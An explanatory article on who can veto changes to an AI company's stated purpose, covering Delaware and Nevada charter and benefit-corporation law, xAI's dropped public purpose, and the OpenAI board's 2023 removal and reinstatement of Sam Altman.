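# Who inside an AI company can veto a change to its stated purpose

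## How a company's purpose is written down, and who must agree to change it

Founders create a corporation by filing a charter with a state government. Delaware law calls this document the certificate of incorporation. Every charter must state what the company is for, in a passage called the purpose clause. Some AI companies have used this clause to commit themselves to something beyond profit, such as developing AI for the benefit of humanity. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all had a public purpose in their founding documents at some point.

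A company's stated purpose lasts only as long as the people who can change it leave it alone. They may be insiders, such as directors, trustees, founders, executives or employees, or they may be outside investors. Sometimes a judge or state official also has a say. Who can refuse a change depends on state law and on what the founders wrote. Companies outside AI have faced this problem for longer, including the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk, the German engineering group Robert Bosch and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

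Delaware's General Corporation Law applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both Delaware corporations. Section 102, in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, lets founders write only that the company will engage in "any lawful act or activity", and many do. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Its charter must name that benefit. Either kind of purpose clause can be changed by default. Section 242, in the Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock*, allows a corporation to "change, substitute, enlarge or diminish" its purposes if the required people agree.

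A company can also stop following its purpose clause without changing it, which is called mission drift. The law offers only a limited remedy. Under section 124, in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, an act beyond the company's stated powers is not invalid for that reason alone, but a shareholder may ask a court to stop it and the state's attorney general may sue.

### Where a promise can sit

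A company's purpose is usually hardest to change when it is written in the charter, because the board and the shareholders must both agree to any amendment.

Bylaws are the internal rules on matters such as the size of the board and the conduct of meetings. Shareholders can always amend them, and directors can too if the charter gives them that power. A bylaw cannot contradict the charter. Bylaws may govern procedure but not specific business decisions, according to *Chancery Invalidates Attempt of Majority Stockholder to Appoint Officers* (2015), a note on a Delaware ruling. A bylaw forbidding the release of a particular AI model would probably be invalid for that reason, unless the charter authorized it.

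A shareholder agreement is a contract between the company and one or more of its shareholders, and it can give a founder or investor a veto over listed acts. The investment bank Moelis & Company gave its founder such rights. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck several of them down because they gave the founder decisions that the law reserves for the board. The legislature then added section 122(18) of the state's corporation law, which lets a board sign a contract that makes the company's acts depend on someone else's consent. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the shareholder had waited nine years to sue. The court reasoned that the same rights would have been lawful in a charter (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*).

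A veto can be written into a contract, but it is weaker there than in the charter. The charter overrides the contract where they conflict, and the parties can ordinarily change the contract without a vote of the other shareholders. If the company breaks the contract, the veto holder may get money rather than a reversal of the act.

Contracts with outsiders, such as a large customer or a supplier of computing power, work similarly. Both sides must agree to a change, and a promise in the contract matters only while the other side is willing to enforce it.

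Published policies are the easiest to change. The managers or directors who issue a safety framework, for example, can normally revise it without anyone else's approval. The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is also a published policy, despite its name. It is a statement of principles, and OpenAI never needed a shareholder vote or a state filing to change it.

### An ordinary amendment, step by step

The board must first pass a resolution that contains the proposed wording and declares it advisable, then put it to the shareholders. The full board has to do this because Section 141, in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, bars a committee from recommending to shareholders any matter on which the law requires their vote, except the election or removal of directors.

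Shareholders cannot start a charter amendment themselves. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 242*, a teaching text, likens the charter to a constitution that the board and shareholders can amend only together. A majority shareholder who wants a new purpose therefore needs a board willing to propose it, or must install one.

The shareholders vote next, and holders of a majority of all outstanding votes must approve the amendment. Not voting therefore has the same effect as voting no. Most other business needs only a majority of the votes present at the meeting, under section 216 in the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice*. A majority of the votes may not be a majority of the shares, because a charter may give one kind of share ten votes and another kind one vote or none. If the original resolution allows it, the board may abandon the amendment after the shareholders approve it,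 at any time before the filing takes effect.

Some amendments also need a class vote, a separate vote by the holders of one kind of share, who can block the change even if everyone else agrees. Section 242 gives a class this vote when an amendment would harm the "powers, preferences, or special rights" of its shares. Fox Corporation and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, both amended their charters to shield officers from paying damages for carelessness. Holders of non-voting shares argued that the ability to sue was one of these "powers", so losing it entitled them to a class vote. Chief Justice Seitz (2024), in *In re Fox Corporation/Snap Inc. Section 242 Litigation*, rejected the argument. Following a 1942 decision, the court held that a class vote is required only when an amendment harms something the charter gives to that class in particular. The ability to sue did not qualify because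 it came with owning any of the company's stock.

By the ruling's reasoning, a new purpose clause would not trigger a class vote by default, because it usually affects every shareholder alike. Anyone who wants a veto over the purpose therefore has to get it written into the charter as a right of a particular class. Deleting the veto would then also require that class's approval, because the amendment would harm one of its special rights.

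A charter may also require a supermajority, a share of votes above one half, such as two thirds or 75%, from shareholders, directors or both. Under section 242(b)(4), only the same supermajority can alter or repeal that requirement. Otherwise, 51% of the votes could delete a 75% requirement and then change the purpose. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code*, approved in June 2026, revised section 242 only for votes on the number of shares a company may issue and left the procedure for changing a purpose as it was.

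### Nonprofits and foundations

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so an amendment usually doesn't need a second vote. In Delaware, the nonprofit's governing body, normally its board, can adopt the amendment by a majority of all its members, unless the charter also requires a vote by the organization's wider membership. If the nonprofit's documents don't define its membership, the law treats the people entitled to elect the directors as members. If the directors elect their own successors, the board is self-perpetuating, and nobody outside it can vote them out.

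The main check comes from the state. An attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, supervises charitable assets on behalf of the public, because a charity has no owners to do it. California shows how this works. A nonprofit's statement of purpose there places its assets in a charitable trust, according to Nonprofit Law Blog's *Amending California Nonprofit Articles of Incorporation*, so that they remain tied to that purpose. Changing the statement does not by itself free them. Under section 5820, in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, the limits on property already in trust survive an amendment, and the attorney general may rule in advance on whether the state would oppose one. A nonprofit that has any assets and wants to become a business corporation needs the attorney general's written approval beforehand, under the provision in Counsel Stack's *California § 5813.5*.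 (California's legal name for this kind of charity is "public benefit corporation". It has nothing to do with Delaware's for-profit PBC.)

Founders of a California nonprofit can add a private check to the public one. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 5812*, the board, the members and anyone else named in the charter must approve an amendment. A paper from the State Bar of California confirms that this other person doesn't have to be a director or a member.

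A foundation-owned firm combines the two forms. It is a business in which a foundation or similar body holds the controlling votes. That body has no owners, so nobody can buy it to gain control of the business.

### The power to refuse, to appoint and to halt

A consent right lets its holder block a specified act by withholding approval, even without allies on the board or a majority of votes. A class vote on changes to the purpose clause is one example.

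An appointment right is the power to choose or remove directors. Directors run the company, but the holder of the right influences decisions only through the people chosen. Directors owe fiduciary duties, the legal obligations of someone who manages what belongs to others, so they cannot simply follow the instructions of whoever appointed them. They must take care over decisions (the duty of care) and put the company's interests ahead of their own (the duty of loyalty). They owe these duties to the corporation and its shareholders in an ordinary company, and to the charitable purpose in a nonprofit.

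Fiduciary duty lets a court examine, often after the fact, how directors used a power they legally held, but it gives nobody a veto. Delaware judges describe director action as "twice-tested", first for legal authority and then for fairness. A charter can weaken this check by excusing directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith.

A safety committee may have halt authority, which is the power to stop a particular act, such as the release of a model, without any say over the charter. If only a board resolution or company policy grants this authority, the board can usually revoke it the same way.

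Staff and investors also have a power that appears in no document. Staff can resign, and investors can sell or refuse to put in more money. An AI company that loses most of its researchers in a month may have little left to govern, so directors with full legal authority to refuse a change can find that refusing would do the company too much damage. Employees can threaten to leave either to defend a mission or because directors are enforcing it.

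### A company with seven directors

Suppose a Delaware company has a purpose clause committing it to develop AI safely for the public. It has seven directors, with one vote each. Of the shareholders' 100 ordinary votes, a group of investors holds 60, the founder 30 and employees 10. A trust holds one special share, which carries none of the 100 votes. The investors want to replace the clause with "any lawful business". Three directors support the change, while the other four and the founder oppose it.

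The four directors can currently block the change by refusing to propose it, but they have to attend the meeting. Four directors make a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so if the three supporters met with only one opponent, the resolution would pass by three votes to one.

The investors can get around this by replacing directors. Directors cannot dismiss one another, as Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* notes, but holders of a majority of the votes can normally remove any director without giving a reason. With 60 votes, the investors can remove the four and elect replacements, and the new board can then propose the amendment.

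| Rule for changing the purpose clause | Who can block it at the start | Who can block it after the investors replace four directors |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (51 votes) | The four directors, or holders of 50 votes | Only holders of 50 votes, so the founder and employees together fail with 40 |
| 75% rule (75 votes) | The four directors, or holders of 26 votes | The founder alone, with 30 |
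| Simple majority plus a class vote for the special share | The four directors, holders of 50 votes, or the trust | The trust alone |

Under a simple majority, then, the directors' veto lasted only as long as the investors allowed it. Small changes to the charter can strengthen it. If the directors sit in three groups, with one group up for election each year, shareholders can remove them early only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. The investors would then need two annual meetings to win four seats. If the charter gives the special share the right to elect the four directors, only the trust can remove them without cause.

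The four directors might also resign without any vote, for example if the company's engineers threatened to quit unless they did. By default, the remaining three directors would fill the empty seats by majority vote, so two people could choose four of the seven members of the next board. A holder of at least 10% of the votes could ask a court to order an election instead, but in this example the investors would win it.

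The founder's block under the 75% rule can also be bypassed if the rule covers only amendments. The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company, had a charter that required two thirds of the votes to amend certain articles. In 2024 its board proposed to convert it into a Nevada corporation, with a new charter that departed from some of those articles. The chief executive controlled about 49% of the votes, almost enough for an ordinary majority but well short of two thirds. In *Gunderson v. The Trade Desk, Inc* (2024), Vice Chancellor Fioravanti held that an ordinary majority was enough, because the clause covered amendments and a conversion is a separate procedure under a different section of the law. Dechert's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules No Supermajority for Nevada Reincorporation* (2024) concludes that a charter must mention mergers and conversions explicitly if a supermajority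 is to apply to them. In the invented company, a 75% rule limited to amendments would let the investors change the purpose through a conversion with their 60 votes, once they controlled the board. A class vote with the same narrow wording would probably fail too.

Even a well-drafted class vote depends on the trust that holds the special share. If the company's board picks the trustees, the four new directors can in time pick trustees who will consent, so replacing the directors defeats the special share after all. Unless something forbids it, the trustees could also give up their power by selling the share or signing an agreement to vote it as someone else directs.

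To find out what a veto over purpose is worth at a particular company, it helps to ask:

- Who can propose a change?
- Who must consent to it?
- Who can remove the people who consent?
- Can the holder of the veto give it away?

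## xAI and the default rules for public benefit corporations

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, incorporated in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, the state's counterpart to the PBC. By May 2024 it had dropped its public purpose. That purpose, as press accounts described it, was the one Nevada law gives every benefit corporation. Delaware law makes a public purpose even easier to drop.

### What Delaware asks of a PBC

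Delaware law broadly defines the public benefit that a PBC must name. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a benefit is any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than shareholders in their capacity as shareholders. Developing AI safely and supporting the arts would both qualify.

When directors balance this benefit against shareholders' money and the interests of the people the company affects, the law does not rank the three or set a minimum for any of them. It treats a balancing decision as proper if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This standard is easy to meet. A board that had studied the safety evidence would probably meet it whether it released an AI model early to please investors or held the model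 back for a year.

Directors without a conflict of interest have a second protection. Unless the charter provides otherwise, their failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith, the two faults for which a charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages. Before 2020, a PBC had to write this protection into its charter. The Delaware General Assembly's *Chapter 256*, an act of July 2020, made it the default.

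The people who are supposed to benefit cannot sue, because the directors owe them no duty on account of the public benefit. The PBC provisions also don't give the attorney general the supervisory role that the office has over charities. Enforcement is left to shareholders, who must together own at least 2% of the company's shares when they sue. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

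Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) put xAI's value at $250 billion. A shareholder would need a 2% stake, worth about $5 billion, to sue a private Delaware PBC of that size over its balancing duty. That is 2,500 times what the shareholder would need after a listing. Shareholders with enough stock to sue a private company are mostly founders and major investors, who may have the least reason to complain that it put profit first. The threshold originally covered only derivative suits, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf, but the 2020 act extended it to every suit over the balancing duty.

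The company must also give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for judging them, and by default the company does not have to show the statement to anyone else. Many states require more. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status as Welcoming* (2020), a law firm's note, lists examples of what other states require and Delaware does not, including outside evaluations, a designated benefit director or officer, and public annual reports.

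### How the vote to leave fell to a simple majority

Delaware's 2013 law creating PBCs originally let a company delete or change its named benefit only with the approval of two thirds of the shares of every class, including shares that ordinarily carried no vote. The rule also covered a merger into a company without the identical benefit, so it left less room for the kind of workaround The Trade Desk used to avoid its own supermajority requirement. Becoming a PBC required the approval of 90% of every class, but that threshold never applied to leaving.

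When a company became a PBC, a shareholder who had not voted for the change could ask a court to set a fair price for their shares and make the company pay it, with exceptions for widely traded stock. The provision gave no such right to a shareholder who objected to the company giving up PBC status. Legislators were evidently more worried about how investors would be affected when a company adopted a public purpose than when it dropped one.

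The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 75* (2015) lowered the vote required to become a public benefit corporation to two thirds. It kept the two-thirds requirement for giving up that status, but counted only stock entitled to vote and dropped the separate vote for each class. The 2020 act removed both two-thirds requirements, leaving the ordinary majority vote under section 242.

The 2020 change removed the two-thirds vote requirement both for becoming a public benefit corporation and for ceasing to be one, as Potter Anderson's *Delaware Makes it Easier for Corporations to Become Public Benefit Corporations* (2020) points out. Law firms presented the change mainly as help for companies that wanted to adopt the model. Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Will Make It Easier* mentions that Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, had urged large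 investors to support it.

The invented company from the previous section illustrates how much changed. Its investors hold 60 votes, its founder 30 and its employees 10, while a trust holds a special non-voting share. Suppose the company is a PBC without extra protections in its charter, and the investors have already installed a friendly board.

| Period | Vote to become a PBC | Vote to drop the status | Who could stop the investors from dropping it |
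|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2015 | 90% of every class, voting or not | Two thirds of every class, voting or not | The trust alone, or the founder and employees together |
| 2015 to 2020 | Two thirds of the voting stock | Two thirds of the voting stock | The founder and employees together |
| Since July 2020 | A majority of the voting stock | A majority of the voting stock | No other shareholder |

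A company can still require a supermajority or class vote in its charter, and Anthropic has added its own protections. Nevada, where xAI incorporated, kept a rule much like Delaware's original one.

### How xAI dropped its public purpose

Peterson reported in The Information that xAI had incorporated as a benefit corporation (*Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*). According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, xAI's aim was a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* uses the same words, which don't mention AI or safety, to define the general public benefit that every benefit corporation in the state must pursue.

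Nevada law did make xAI somewhat accountable for its purpose. A benefit corporation must send its shareholders an annual report, post it on any website it has, and measure itself against a standard that an independent body developed. The company may apply the standard itself, and nobody has to audit the result, so The Decoder was wrong to take this to mean that an outsider would assess xAI every year. The board must also state whether, in its opinion, the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose.

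More people can sue than in Delaware. Holders of 2% of any class of shares can sue on the company's behalf, and so can a single director, even if the other directors object. The company's articles or bylaws can also give anyone else the right to sue, so a founder could give that right to an outside safety group. However, neither the company nor its directors owe damages for failing to create the promised benefit.

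Ending public benefit corporation status takes two thirds of the votes of each class and series of stock, including those that otherwise have no vote. A company can raise that threshold in its own documents but cannot lower it. Anyone who held more than a third of a single class could therefore have kept xAI a benefit corporation by withholding approval.

CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada filings, that xAI had ended its benefit corporation status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its public mission. The change had stayed out of the news for more than a year. Nevada's benefit corporation rules do not require a company to announce that it is giving up the status, so outsiders had to check state records to find out. The annual report offered little warning, because companies have 120 days after their fiscal year ends to send it, and at most one could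 have fallen due before xAI left.

It is unclear who held xAI's votes in May 2024. Development Corporate's *The Common Control Troika*, a commentary on xAI's later mergers, describes them as deals between companies under common control, which suggests that Musk was the controlling shareholder by the time of the mergers. Nevada law required two thirds of every class of shares, rather than a bare majority, to remove the purpose. Assuming xAI followed the required procedure, either Musk and his allies held enough votes themselves or outside investors voted with them, and no group with more than a third of any class blocked the change.

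### What survived the mergers with X and SpaceX

xAI's parent company acquired the owner of the social network X in March 2025. On February 2, 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026) noted that Nevada records listed SpaceX as xAI's "managing member". That term normally means the owner in charge of a limited liability company, a form that needs neither a board of directors nor a shareholder vote. If so, SpaceX can set xAI's purpose without asking anyone else.

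SpaceX's charter contains no public purpose that xAI could inherit. The *Restated Certificate of Formation*, which SpaceX signed in June 2026 for filing in Texas, allows the company to engage in "any lawful act or activity".

The charter does contain strong vetoes, but they protect Musk's position. Class B shares carry ten votes each, while the Class A shares that SpaceX sold to the public carry one. The company may issue new Class B shares only to Musk or to a narrow group of relatives, trusts and other entities connected to him. The Class B holders elect at least 51% of the directors, and only they can remove those directors. Without their separate consent, no one can dismiss Musk as chairman, chief executive or director, merge SpaceX with another company, or change the rules on electing the board. Where Texas law would otherwise require a supermajority of shareholders, the charter requires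 only a simple majority.

SpaceX's draft prospectus, the *S-1/A* (2026), states that Musk can control any matter that needs shareholder approval. He could therefore have a public purpose added to the charter and later removed. The vetoes may also soon matter in a merger. Rao and Hoffman (2026), in *SpaceX and Tesla mega-merger under discussion*, reported in October that Musk was making the case for combining SpaceX and Tesla. In a direct merger, the Class B holders could veto the deal, but SpaceX's other shareholders would have no public purpose to invoke.

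Most of xAI's co-founders left soon after the SpaceX deal, between February and late March 2026. Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that an investor group complained to the US securities regulator that SpaceX had not disclosed these departures. Musk wrote in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". By then xAI had not been a public benefit corporation for nearly two years, so the co-founders had no legal public benefit purpose to defend.

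### Restraint or permission

The xAI case gives little support to the argument that the public benefit corporation form restrains a founder, who has to make a public commitment, report on it and risk a lawsuit. xAI's commitment was generic, and its shareholders ended it before a second report was due.

A better defense is that legislators meant to permit public-minded choices, not to compel them. In an ordinary company, shareholders may sue directors who sacrifice profit for the public. If a PBC's board delays a model for six months and loses a billion dollars in sales, the directors can answer that the law required them to weigh more than money. Investors who want to challenge the decision have to meet the ownership threshold and then show that no sensible person would have made it. This helps a founder who cares about safety and has impatient investors, but it doesn't help investors or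 employees if the founder stops caring about safety.

The status may still have some value as a restraint. xAI's vote to drop it suggests that the reports and the risk of a suit were a burden, although a wish to simplify the company for new investors could also explain the vote. Nevada law also lets a company declare that a specific benefit, such as safety, takes priority over other interests, but the shareholders can remove that declaration by the same two-thirds vote that ends the status.

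The founder of a Nevada company who wanted to protect its purpose from such a vote could issue a single share of a separate class to an independent trust. Because every class must approve the exit, the trust could veto it even if its share carried no other votes. Delaware's statute allowed the same arrangement until 2015.

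## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the removal of its chief executive, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began as a nonprofit without shareholders, so investors could not vote to abandon its purpose, as xAI's did. Its directors chose one another, and few insiders at an AI company have held as much formal power. In November 2023, four directors used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later, Altman returned to the job, and three of the four directors were leaving the board.

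### Who could change the purpose

OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), a filing with California's attorney general, includes the Delaware charter of December 2015 and the first bylaws. The charter's purpose clause committed OpenAI to funding research, development and distribution of AI technology that would "benefit the public". OpenAI would also "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning release it for anyone to use. Another article of the charter irrevocably dedicated OpenAI's property to these purposes.

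According to its charter, OpenAI had no members, but the bylaws of January 2016 made the directors its members for as long as they sat on the board. Either way, nobody outside the board had a vote. The directors elected and removed directors, and voted on charter amendments both as the board and as the members. On a board of six, changing the purpose took four votes, so three directors could block a change.

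Unlike the directors of an ordinary company, OpenAI's directors could, as members, dismiss one another. A majority could do this by signing a written consent, without a reason, a meeting or advance notice to the others. Four of six directors could therefore remove the other two in an afternoon and then, as the whole remaining board, dismiss the chief executive with a second signed document. These rules may have changed by 2023. The 2016 bylaws limited the board to seven people, but an announcement by OpenAI (2019) listed eight directors, so the directors had probably amended the bylaws by then.

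OpenAI also rewrote its purpose. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes a version of the charter filed in April 2020. It gave the purpose as ensuring that "artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" and no longer included the commitment to open source. (OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.) A coalition of nonprofits, foundations and labor leaders argued in its *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that OpenAI had illegally diverted donations made under the old wording.

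OpenAI also changed the mission statement in its annual tax filings, which it can do without amending its charter. In 2021, the stated aim changed from advancing "digital intelligence" to building "general-purpose artificial intelligence" (Fortune, 2026).

### The capped-profit company

By 2019 OpenAI expected to need billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it set up a for-profit company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit's control. Investors in the first round could receive at most 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later investors.

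The founders considered the public benefit corporation (PBC) form inadequate. Not for Private Gain quotes a 2019 comment in which co-founder Greg Brockman said OpenAI needed to "custom-write rules" such as capped returns, full nonprofit control and a fiduciary duty to the OpenAI Charter. OpenAI LP had to put its principles ahead of profit, whereas a PBC balances the two. Every investor and employee signed an agreement accepting this, even if they lost their entire stake as a result.

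OpenAI later moved the business into a limited liability company with a similar rule. Under the company's operating agreement, its governing contract, duties to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", as Not for Private Gain noted in a follow-up letter. The agreement also included a statement that investors would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. The nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, at which point Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology would end.

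Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had no right to appoint directors. According to The Fletcher School, Microsoft had invested $13 billion by November 2023 but had no seat on the nonprofit's board. The board was not completely separate from investors, because Reid Hoffman was a director in 2019 while his charitable foundation was an investor. But the other directors had chosen him, and he had left the board by November 2023.

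In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that these safeguards were the reason OpenAI would stay focused on its mission. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, later testified that the structure worked only if management kept the board informed. Helen Toner, a director from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) report on her testimony.

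### How a majority against Altman formed

Toner and McCauley gave this evidence in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, a co-founder who left the board in 2018. After a three-week trial in 2026, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Several of the people involved in Altman's firing testified under oath, but the verdict did not settle whether the board was right to fire him, because Musk's claims concerned charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

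Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, records that he was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That majority emerged after Hoffman, Shivon Zilis, Will Hurd and Holden Karnofsky, all listed as directors in an earlier tax filing published by ProPublica, left the board. By November 2023 their seats had not been filled, and six directors remained.

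| Director | Position in November 2023 | Part in the removal | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Lost his job and board seat | Chief executive again; rejoined the board in 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and board chairman | Lost his board seat, then resigned | Returned to the company, but not the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Voted for it | Left the board |
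| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted for it | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted for it | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown researcher | Voted for it | Left the board |

At the request of at least one of the three outside directors, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo to the outside directors by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

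The memo named people the board might want to speak to. Sutskever had not interviewed several of those whose experiences it described, and he recalled no discussion among the directors about doing so. One allegation concerned whether the model GPT-4 Turbo had needed review by an internal safety board. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. He had relied on Murati's account, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

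### 17 to 22 November 2023

On Friday, 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors said this had hindered their work and that they had lost confidence in him, but they gave no examples. Murati became interim chief executive. Brockman was to step down as chairman and stay at the company, but he resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE (2023) relayed a report that three researchers were also leaving, including the director of research and the head of a team that evaluated risks from AI.

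Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had received no warning of the firing. Microsoft publicly promised to keep working with Murati and her team. According to The American Bazaar, Microsoft also had a backup plan within 24 hours to hire OpenAI's senior executives and much of its staff if OpenAI collapsed.

That weekend the directors discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders had earlier worked at OpenAI. By Sutskever's account, Anthropic would have led the combined company. He opposed the idea, the other directors were more receptive, and it went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles. McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

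Executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying, in effect, that it would be consistent. Toner had a legal point, because the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's purpose. OpenAI had even promised in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to building AGI. But employees now had reason to believe the board might accept the loss of their company.

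Talks on Altman's return failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch. Meyer (2023) reported in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama* that Altman and Brockman had agreed by Monday, 20 November, to join Microsoft. In a letter published that day, OpenAI employees threatened to follow them unless the directors reinstated the two men and resigned. The employees wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed.

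The signatories included Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever, who had voted to fire him. Sutskever publicly expressed regret and said at the trial that he had signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed (Fortune, 2026). Three board members still supported the decision. Nadella was calling for changes to OpenAI's governance, saying "Surprises are bad" in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023).

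On Tuesday Altman discussed possible new directors by text message with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed a three-person board of D'Angelo, the technology executive Bret Taylor, and the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought Summers was too risky. "Can you guys live with it?" Altman asked. Nadella later testified that Altman had started the conversation and that OpenAI's board was free to ignore his suggestions.

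OpenAI announced a settlement early on Wednesday, 22 November, US Eastern time. Altman returned as chief executive with the board he had proposed, but the outgoing directors won some concessions: Altman and Brockman stayed off the board, D'Angelo kept his seat, and the new directors had the law firm WilmerHale investigate the episode.

### What the directors could do and what they could sustain

The directors still had all their legal powers on Tuesday night. Neither Microsoft nor the employees could vote them out, and no court had ordered them to leave. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofits whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, said that a board may properly fire a chief executive who is not advancing the mission. WilmerHale similarly found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, according to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024.

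The directors could have done little with those powers without the staff. The nonprofit reported just two employees in its 2023 tax filing, because nearly everyone worked for the company underneath it. If the directors had refused to resign, they would still have controlled OpenAI's models, contracts and name, but most of the people who could use them would have gone to work for Microsoft. Nadella testified that "it all just doesn't disappear" and that Microsoft would have kept its position in the technology even if OpenAI had imploded (Courthouse News, *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*).

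Accounts differ on why the staff turned against the board so quickly. The directors had certainly prepared badly. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". Nadella, who called the episode "amateur city", said he never got a specific explanation for the firing. The directors thus asked the staff and OpenAI's largest investor to trust them without showing either any evidence. Their secrecy before the firing is easier to defend, since they believed Altman would have stopped them had he known, but that does not explain why they still gave no examples to support their decision once he was gone.

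Employees also had money at stake. They held interests in the capped-profit company, and the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy some of these at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The firing put that sale in doubt. A financial motive could explain why so many signed, but so could loyalty to Altman or fear for their jobs and research. Sutskever's case is a reason for caution about the financial explanation, because he voted to fire Altman despite having a stake himself and testified that he was not worried about it that weekend. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) put the stake's value at about $7 billion by the time of the trial.

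A third explanation is that OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers, which it could not have replaced quickly or cheaply. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, and had diverted scarce capacity from its own AI teams, according to GeekWire. But Microsoft also relied on OpenAI for much of its core technology, and it publicly promised continued support. Microsoft's job offer was the more effective pressure. Hundreds of people would ordinarily struggle to leave together and resume the same work elsewhere, but Microsoft had the money and computing power to take them all, which made the threat in the letter credible. Nadella said he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman from starting a rival or joining Google or Musk, but the offer could help bring about a change of board even if he did not intend one.

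The staff may have been right to reject the firing. The best evidence for this is WilmerHale's review, which, according to OpenAI's summary, found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" and attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But OpenAI did not publish the full report, and the directors who oversaw the review, Taylor and Summers, had joined the board through the settlement that restored Altman. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

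The sworn testimony points the other way. Toner described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candor, with no single cause. McCauley said the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them. Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). A board can have good grounds to fire a chief executive who has misled it even if no product was unsafe. The employees had not seen the evidence, so they could hardly have judged whether these directors had such grounds.

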